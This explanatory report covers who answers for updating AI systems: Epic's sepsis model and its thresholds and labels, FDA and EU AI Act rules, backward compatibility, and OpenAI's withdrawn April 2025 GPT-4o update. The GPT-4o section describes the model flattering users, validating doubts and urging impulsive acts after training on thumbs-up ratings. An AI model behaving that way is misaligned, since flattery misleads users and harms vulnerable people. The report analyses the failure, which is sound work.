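Copying another hospital's threshold could be a serious mistake. Michigan, which used a threshold of 14, would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more alerts at Michigan's. Epic suggests starting at 25 and then choosing a threshold based on local tests. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

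Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, but most at Michigan and Oregon began later. Michigan and Oregon also run specialist centres with more complicated patients.

These AUCs leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic considers scores from a patient's first hour unreliable if no blood count is available, and advises hospitals to disregard them. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. Retraining would not help them, but a hospital could get reliable scores for some of them by testing blood sooner.

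### How many false alarms staff would see

Most published AUCs for the model use only each patient's highest score, but staff may see a new alert every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the results by patient and by prediction, with a threshold of 25. The AUC was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

The first method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For a patient who develops sepsis, it counts only the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, so it ignores a false alert two days earlier. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model less time to raise false alerts about them. The second method's results depend on how researchers calculate the AUC. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the hospital stay and averaged them, whereas Dutta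 and colleagues pooled their predictions and found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues calculated that muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, which is close to guessing. A false alert at 9 am can block a correct one at 3 pm, and patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off early false alerts. A hospital can therefore make a model less useful by changing only how alerts are displayed.

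None of the three studies measured whether version 2 saves lives.

### Three definitions and three sets of labels

Dutta and colleagues scored the same visits against three definitions of sepsis. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. The US government uses SEP-1 to measure how hospitals treat sepsis, and it looks for signs of inflammation and organ failure. Public health officials count cases with the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires organ failure and several days of antibiotics.

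| Definition | Visits with sepsis (of 198,494) | AUC | Share of correct flags at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model and its scores were identical in all three rows, and only the labels changed. At least 3,466 visits (5,832 − 2,366) counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1, so an alert during one of them was correct by the first definition and false by the second. The AUC was higher under SEP-1, but alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases.

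Sepsis labels are usually harder to check than photograph labels, because rereading a patient's file cannot settle which definition of sepsis is right. Epic defended itself by telling Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition" and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed version 1. The claim about timing may be true of the early work, but doctors published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before the release, so Epic could have tested the finished model against it.

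All three definitions can also hide the model's worst mistakes. Sepsis-3, for instance, leaves out patients who never received a culture and antibiotics. If the model gives a septic patient a low score and the doctors miss the illness too, the program labels the patient "no sepsis" and counts the low score as correct. To find such cases, a doctor would have to read a sample of unflagged patients' files.

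### Who is responsible after local training

A hospital that got poor results from version 1 could blame coefficients that it had no power to change. With version 2, the hospital supplies the training records and sets the threshold, while Epic still chooses the method, the inputs and the definition of sepsis. Either could cause a missed case or a flood of false alarms:

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
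|---|---|
| Staff matched a laboratory result to the wrong input | The hospital |
| The training records came from an unusual period, such as a pandemic | The hospital, though Epic could warn customers about such periods |
| The model ignores useful evidence, such as doctors' written notes | Epic |
| The threshold dates from before the last retraining | The hospital |
| The definition of sepsis does not fit the hospital's purpose | Epic, which chose it, and the hospital, which knew its purpose |

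Local training also makes it harder to learn from other hospitals. Hatherley points out that copies of a model trained on different data can disagree, so a doctor who works at two hospitals may get different answers about identical patients. The AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham applies only to that group's copy. If another hospital's copy fails, Epic can say that its method works elsewhere, and the hospital can say that it followed Epic's instructions.

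The hospital could test these claims by running the general form silently alongside its own copy. If only the local copy performed badly, the likely cause would be the hospital's data or input matching. If both performed badly, the more likely causes would be Epic's choice of method and inputs, or a fault in the hospital's records that affected both.

Retraining can also disrupt how staff use the model. They learn from experience when to trust a score, and Hatherley cites research in which teams of people and software performed much worse after an update until the people adjusted. A nurse who has learned that a score of 30 is worrying may have to learn a new threshold. The hospital is best placed to warn nurses because it knows when the update happens.

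The hospital should watch the alerts, set the threshold and decide when to pause the model, since it sees the patients and can act the same day. Epic is better placed to say how often hospitals should retrain it and what tests a new copy must pass, because Epic can compare results from many customers. Leaving all of this to hospitals would be risky because, as Wong and colleagues note, health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

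Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. A hospital could reasonably have relied on Epic's figures in 2019, but one that still uses version 1 without testing it bears much more of the blame for the model's errors, because the evidence against that version is public and a better one exists. Epic shares that blame as long as it supplies version 1.

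### Whether the US regulator has approved the updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise updates to a medical device in advance. Normally, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a cleared device must apply again. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan still needs the usual assessment.

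Such a plan could cover local training. It might let each hospital retrain once a year on its own recent records, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis. A new copy would have to reach a stated accuracy on patients it had not trained on, or the hospital would go back to the old one. Adding doctors' notes as an input would fall outside the plan. An investigator could then check whether the hospital had skipped a required test or Epic had set the standard too low. (European law has its own rules on who answers for a modified system.)

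Epic's model does not appear to have such a plan, because it does not appear to have FDA clearance. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general decision support software, and that Bayesian Health, a smaller company, had just become the first to obtain clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. Epic's model scores patients every 15 minutes, so it might have counted as the first if it had already been cleared.

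Whether Epic needs clearance depends on an exemption in US law for some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must, among other things, let professionals review the basis for its advice so that they do not rely mainly on the advice itself. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) argues that staff are unlikely to have time for this review when a decision is urgent. Its examples of software that counts as a medical device include programs that analyse a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert staff. This description closely fits Epic's model, although the guidance names no products and is not legally binding.

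A cleared tool can still lack an authorised change plan and raise many false alarms. The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's tool on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months after receiving the application, but did not authorise a change plan, so the company must assess whether each significant change to its model needs a new application. In a test on 7,732 hospital visits, the tool caught 79 per cent of sepsis cases, but only 11.7 per cent of its flags were correct, according to the application summary published by Innolitics.

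Closer regulation also has drawbacks. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's move from one-time approval to continuing oversight favours large suppliers and forces hospitals to build new skills to manage these tools. Hospitals that train version 2 already need many of those skills, including matching inputs, testing the model and choosing a threshold. A small hospital without these skills may be safer using the general model with a threshold it has tested than a locally trained model that nobody has checked.

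## User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI decides when to change the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, whereas hospitals that use version 2 of Epic's sepsis model decide when to retrain it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers were part of the cause.

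The update changed GPT-4o, the large language model that ChatGPT used by default. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April, a date that Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) confirms.

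The updated model flattered users, sometimes comically. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI also found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

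### How ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

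The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rating is a kind of label, but it records whether the user liked the answer, not whether the answer was good. Ratings often reflect quality, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they are less reliable when the user is mistaken. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer.

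Suppose somebody asks about a plan to put their savings into a cereal café. One answer points out the risks and the other praises the plan. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the ratings carry:

| Weight on ratings | Weight on main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
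|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.58 | Frank |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.74 | Flattering |

Nobody has changed a rating or an answer between the rows. The preference reverses once the ratings carry more than half the weight.

The example also shows how testing changes separately can miss the problem. If the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each add 0.2, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI's update also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

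OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no weights, so outsiders cannot check it. It had first given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Collecting more ratings would not have solved the problem, because the error is systematic. A larger sample of people who enjoy being agreed with would give a more precise estimate with the same bias. Timing makes the problem worse, because the café's founder presses thumbs-up on the day of the conversation and nothing records how the founder feels about the advice a year later.

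### Why the test results outweighed the testers' doubts

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests mostly focused on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also had conversations with the model that they called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

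The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. They were also more likely to come back to it each day, according to four employees who spoke to The New York Times. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable figures, and it released the update on the basis of the figures.

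The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than such a small group would usually get.

Accounts differ on how clearly testers expressed those doubts. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for the chatbot's manner had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the release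 process missed a concern that staff were already discussing.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

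OpenAI built and ran ChatGPT, so the error was its own. Users who pressed thumbs-up did nothing wrong, because the button was only for saying whether they liked an answer. The company accepted that interpreting their feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

### Instructions, restoration and retraining

OpenAI's quickest remedy was to rewrite the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the two versions. The old one instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem, though it had seemed a likely cause. The model had learned the behavior in training, and the new instructions were a temporary measure to counteract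 it.

| Correction | Time in this case | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | Every new ChatGPT conversation | The model keeps the habit |
| Restore an earlier model | About a day | Everything the update changed | Loses the improvements and brings back older faults |
| Train a new model | Months | The cause of the fault | May cause new errors, and users may dislike the result |

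Restoring the earlier model removed the new reward signal's effects without anyone having to work out which change had caused the harm. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones.

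That choice left a milder form of the fault in use until August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, so it cannot explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. The cases also do not show how often the March version was the cause.

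None of the three corrections changes advice that people have already received. If the chatbot encouraged someone to quit a job on Saturday, that person got no correction on Tuesday unless they read the news.

GPT-5 drew the opposite complaint from some users, who found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had stopped offering GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. The head of ChatGPT called that decision "a miss" in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* and said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

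### How a better model can break a customer's product

Many organisations build products on a model that another firm updates. They have usually adapted their work to the old model's behaviour, so an update can cause new errors even if the model gets better on average. An update is backward compatible if the new version still works where the old one did.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) describe a finance department that checks expense receipts for fraud using a purchased character-recognition model and a list of fake company names, such as "Nlke", with a lower-case L instead of an i. The researchers trained one model on a small, clean set of character images and a second on five times as many images, with some labels swapped between similar characters, such as "i" and "l" or "0" and "o".

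| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 64% | 77% |
| Accuracy on the digit 0 | 89% | 10% |
| Accuracy on lower-case L | 77% | 17% |
| Accuracy on capital Z | 79% | 21% |
| Estimated chance of misreading "Nlke" | 55% | 86.4% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would release the new model. The department would then miss most receipts from "Nlke", because its list works only if the model reads every character correctly. The new model also got worse at reading capital Z, whose labels nobody had swapped. The last row is calculated from the accuracy on each character, not a count of real fraud, and both models are poor by current standards. But the same thing could happen with more accurate models if a product relies on the cases that got worse.

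Srivastava and colleagues propose two measures that would reveal the problem. Suppose the warehouse tests an old and a new camera model on the same 1,000 parcels:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old model wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent. The first measure is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gives, here 870 of 900, or 96.7 per cent. The second is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, here 40 of 70, or 57 per cent. The other 30 mistakes are new, and the packers have not learned to watch for them.

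Even retraining on identical data produces new mistakes, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. When the researchers retrained a simple credit-scoring model in this way, about 22 per cent of the second model's errors were new.

Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of several openly available models. In five updates within the same family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, yet each new version got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. One older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these reversals when the overall improvement was small. The reversal rate exceeded 60 per cent in some tests,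 though on tasks such as summarising, where scores vary continuously, even a slight drop can count as a reversal.

Developers can reduce reversals. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that blending the internal settings of the old and new models cut reversals by up to a factor of three while keeping the gain in accuracy. Sheng and Lu instead tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model, which helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Only one of the three cases they single out showed a clear net gain, equivalent to about three problems in a set of 164. Most of their warning signs also require access to a model's inner workings, which customers of a company like OpenAI do not have.

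### Fixed versions

The simplest protection for a customer is a fixed version, a copy of the model that the developer promises not to change. Each fixed version has its own name, often with a date. Software that requests that name keeps getting the same model, while software that requests the general name gets the current version. The finance department could stay on the old model, test the new one on a few hundred known fake receipts, and switch only after changing its list.

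A fixed version also keeps its faults. A customer's product that relied on a fixed version of a flattering model would continue to flatter users after the developer had corrected the fault in other versions. Developers also eventually withdraw old versions. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, despite objections from users who thought its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A fixed version therefore gives customers time to test an update, but seldom lets them refuse updates permanently.

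O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advise developers to prepare for sudden withdrawals by agreeing with customers in advance on what the developer may restrict, arranging fallback systems and notifying customers when they act. Their advice was written for catastrophic risks, but a firm whose customer-service chatbot starts praising customers' complaints needs much the same arrangements.

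These arrangements also affect who is to blame. If the developer changes the model without notice and fake receipts get through, most of the fault is the developer's, because the finance department had no chance to test. If the developer gave notice and offered a fixed version, the department shares the blame for switching without checking its list, which the developer had never seen. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a record of which version read each receipt. (Whether both firms should be jointly liable for a continuously updated system is a separate legal question.)

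### User feedback after the withdrawal

OpenAI kept using feedback from its users after it withdrew the update. In August 2025 it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, describes a component that chooses which model should answer each question. OpenAI continuously trains this component on signals that include users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness, which a thumbs-up cannot establish.

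OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". This may satisfy people who want warmth without imposing it on everyone, but the people who choose it may be those who are vulnerable to flattery.

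In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model planned for release in October because of safety concerns, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI had released an update despite its testers' doubts and then had to withdraw it. Stopping a model before release delays the developer, but it happens before any user has acted on the model's advice or any customer has built a product around it.

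## European rules on who must oversee, correct and update

OpenAI decided for itself when to withdraw its flattering model and how to repair it. For some systems, the European Union is turning such decisions into legal duties. Its AI Act divides responsibility for checking data, supervising outputs and repairing faults between the developer and the deployer. The new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by faulty software.

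### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains the two ways a system can fall into this class. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may appear on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave the series support or comments.)

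A sepsis alert sold to European hospitals would normally be classed as high-risk because it is a medical device. So would software that marks pupils' work or ranks job applicants, because of its purpose. The warehouse's parcel camera would probably not be high-risk, because under an amendment of July 2026 a system used only for quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

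Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for purposes on the list and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as the sepsis alert.

A developer that lawfully supplies the first copy of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives developers a reason to leave an ageing model alone, which can be harmful if hospitals' patients change, as they did with Epic's first sepsis model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a firm that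 supplies public hospitals probably could not put off compliance indefinitely.

### How the Act divides the work

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains most of the developer's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, part of the European Commission's online guide, gives the deployer's duties.

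| Task | Developer | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test on data that are relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Article 10) | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative enough |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
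| Feedback loops | Reduce them as far as possible in systems that keep learning (Article 15) | No specific duty |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from the system's use (Article 72) | Follow the instructions, watch how the system works and inform the developer where relevant |
| Correction | Immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell deployers (Article 20) | Suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk, and report serious incidents |

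Oversight is the clearest example of shared work. The developer has to build the override, and the deployer has to assign someone able and allowed to use it. A hospital could not blame the developer if it gave the job to a trainee who needed a consultant's permission to disregard a score, but it could if the software offered no way to disregard one.

The rules on data treat developers and deployers less evenly. Article 10 covers labelling and cleaning as well as the choice of data, but it requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so a single wrong label would be unlikely to breach it. A developer that never checked its labels, or whose labelling rules had an obvious gap, would find it much harder to defend itself. The deployer's duty on data does not mention errors. A hospital that sends the model a wrong blood result is more likely to breach its separate duty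 to follow the instructions, which should specify, where appropriate, what data the model needs.

The rule on feedback loops may have a gap because it applies to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. A developer that retrains its system once a year could argue that the rule doesn't apply, since the system learns only when the developer retrains it. The simulated hospital models were retrained yearly, and the loop still made them worse. Article 10 should cover some of these cases, because it requires developers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. But in a hospital, predictions affect later data through doctors' decisions, and the Act does not expressly require the hospital to record what its doctors would have done without the prediction.

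The Digital Omnibus left Articles 14, 15, 20 and 26 unchanged but altered some related rules. Developers and deployers of AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The change matters less for high-risk systems, whose overseers must still be competent.

The Omnibus also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias and correct it, which the original Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do. Deployers may use such data only when no other data would do, and subject to strict safeguards. A hospital could now check whether a model misses more cases in one ethnic group, though it has no duty to. A developer without access to the patients' records might never discover this.

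For medical devices, the division of duties may change again. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product rules give equal protection and can therefore replace parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26 is not included. The developer of a sepsis alert might then follow mainly medical device law for some of its work, while the hospital would keep all its duties under the AI Act.

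### When a deployer becomes the developer in law

A deployer can take on the developer's duties without writing any software. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this happens: the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that buys access to a general chatbot and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the chatbot itself has not changed.

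A "substantial modification" is a change after sale that meets two conditions. First, the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects whether the system still meets those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Whoever makes such a change needs a new assessment. Schnurr notes that EU guidance on product law generally allows a manufacturer to reuse test results for anything the modification did not affect.

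The original developer then stops being the legal provider of that particular system. It must still give its successor technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and made a breach punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception seems to suit the chatbot's maker better than the maker of a sepsis alert, whose product was high-risk from the start.

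The Act treats planned changes differently because the assessment has already covered them. A developer might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year on the same kinds of data, and promise that each new version will catch at least 60 per cent of cases with at least 15 per cent of its alerts correct. A version that reaches 64 and 17 per cent stays within the plan. One that reaches 64 and 9 per cent does not, even though it catches more cases than the plan requires. The instructions must describe planned changes, so that the hospital knows what to expect. (American change control plans for medical devices work in a similar way.)

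Without this exception, a developer might need a new assessment for every retraining and would probably retrain less often. The exception also lets the developer choose how broad to make the initial assessment. Schnurr points out that a broad one shifts the later burden of reassessment between the developer and its customers. A broad plan requires more testing from the developer at the start and leaves the developer as the legal provider of versions that its customers have retrained.

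Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs:

| Later change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also assesses existing staff for promotion, adds attendance data and analyses applicants' videos | Probably |
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups |
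| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, since the risk may change although the code does not |
| The supplier installs a newer language model underneath | It depends on what the supplier planned for |

Some of these cases seem easier to settle than Schnurr suggests. The Act defines a system's purpose to include the specific context of its use, so using software assessed for shop assistants to rank future managers looks like a new purpose. Moving a cut-off within a range that the instructions allow looks like ordinary use, because the developer foresaw it. Retraining is the hardest case because it is routine maintenance but can unintentionally change how a model treats older applicants.

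A planned update to one system can also cause harm by changing how a second system behaves. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before an operation and a second to monitor them on the ward afterwards. The second raises the alarm sooner for patients the first rated high-risk. The first system's developer then recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If some of them move from high to medium risk, the ward system will wait longer before raising an alarm about them. The combination behaves differently, though perhaps neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Only the hospital can easily see both systems, so it should ask for notice of updates and test the two together.

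The Commission is supposed to clarify such questions. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on the duties are to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical devices does.

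### What the Product Liability Directive adds

The AI Act punishes breaches with fines, which do not go to the people harmed. Those people must bring a separate claim for compensation, and the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes some claims about software easier from December 2026.

Under product liability law, an injured person needs to prove only that the product was defective, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused it, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The previous directive, from 1985, did not make clear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

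It also deals with products that change after sale. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. This defence fails if the defect came from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as:

- a software update
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification that the manufacturer made or agreed to.

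The directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates, but it makes them liable for some of the consequences if they don't. A product is not defective just because a better version exists, so a European patient harmed by something like the first Epic sepsis model could not rely only on the existence of a second version. The patient would have a much stronger case with evidence that the old model had become unsafe and that the developer could have sent a fix.

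An organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. According to DataGuidance, an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as such a modification, and "manufacturer" includes an organisation that makes a product for its own use. The modifier is not liable if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect.

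Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a warehouse business cannot use it to recover the cost of smashed goods. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of data that are not used for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or lost opportunities, so an applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. If police acted on a misread number plate, the driver might have a claim against the camera's manufacturer for a diagnosed trauma disorder, but not for being late for work.

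According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, because the modified version counts as newly supplied.

A directive also takes effect mainly through national laws, unlike the AI Act, which applies directly. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws. A patient in Spain, for example, will therefore sue under Spanish law. If a state is late, a patient there cannot normally use the directive against a private company, but the courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they could. States that meet the deadline may still differ on some points, including whether a manufacturer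 can be liable for a defect that no scientist could have detected at the time.

The two laws also start to apply at different times. Under the new liability rules, courts presume that a product was defective if the claimant proves it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A patient injured by a sepsis alert in 2027 could use these rules, but could not rely on a breach of Articles 10 or 14, which will not apply to the alert until August 2028. The patient would have to point to medical device law instead.

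A third law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue deployers by making some of the evidence easier to obtain in claims based on fault, such as a claim that a hospital had used a system carelessly. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has proposed no successor. European law therefore helps a patient with evidence against a developer, but a patient suing a hospital for careless use has to rely on national negligence law.

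### One wrong score with three causes

Suppose a hospital buys a new sepsis alert in 2029, when both laws apply, and sets the threshold at 25. A woman arrives with sepsis. Her score should be 40, but the screen shows 8. Doctors start treatment six hours late, and she loses a leg. Who is liable depends on why the score was wrong.

In another version of the case, a new blood analyser had come onto the market three months earlier, and the model misread its results. The developer told hospitals not to use the alert with the new analyser until they had installed a free update. The hospital owned the analyser, but nobody there acted on the message. The developer has done what Article 20 requires. The hospital has broken its duties to follow the instructions and to suspend a system it had reason to think was dangerous, and the woman has a strong negligence claim against it. Her claim against the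 developer is weak, because the software was safe when sold and only the hospital could install the update.

That changes if the model had misread ordinary analysers from the first day. The software would have been defective when sold, and the developer would be liable to her for the full harm even though the hospital had ignored the warning. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

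In the second version, the hospital gives the model faulty data. Its laboratory starts to report lactate, which often rises in sepsis, in millimoles per litre, but the model needs it in milligrams per decilitre. One millimole per litre is about 9 milligrams per decilitre, so the woman's worrying result of 4 should be entered as 36. Instead it is entered as 4, which looks harmless. The hospital controls this data and has not followed the instructions on units, so it is again likely to be liable for negligence.

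The developer is more exposed to liability here than in the first version. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors from its interaction with people and other systems. Hospitals use both units, so a mix-up is easy to foresee. A simple check could have detected that every lactate result on the ward had fallen by about nine-tenths overnight. If the software had no such check, the woman could argue that it was defective, and the hospital's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed her.

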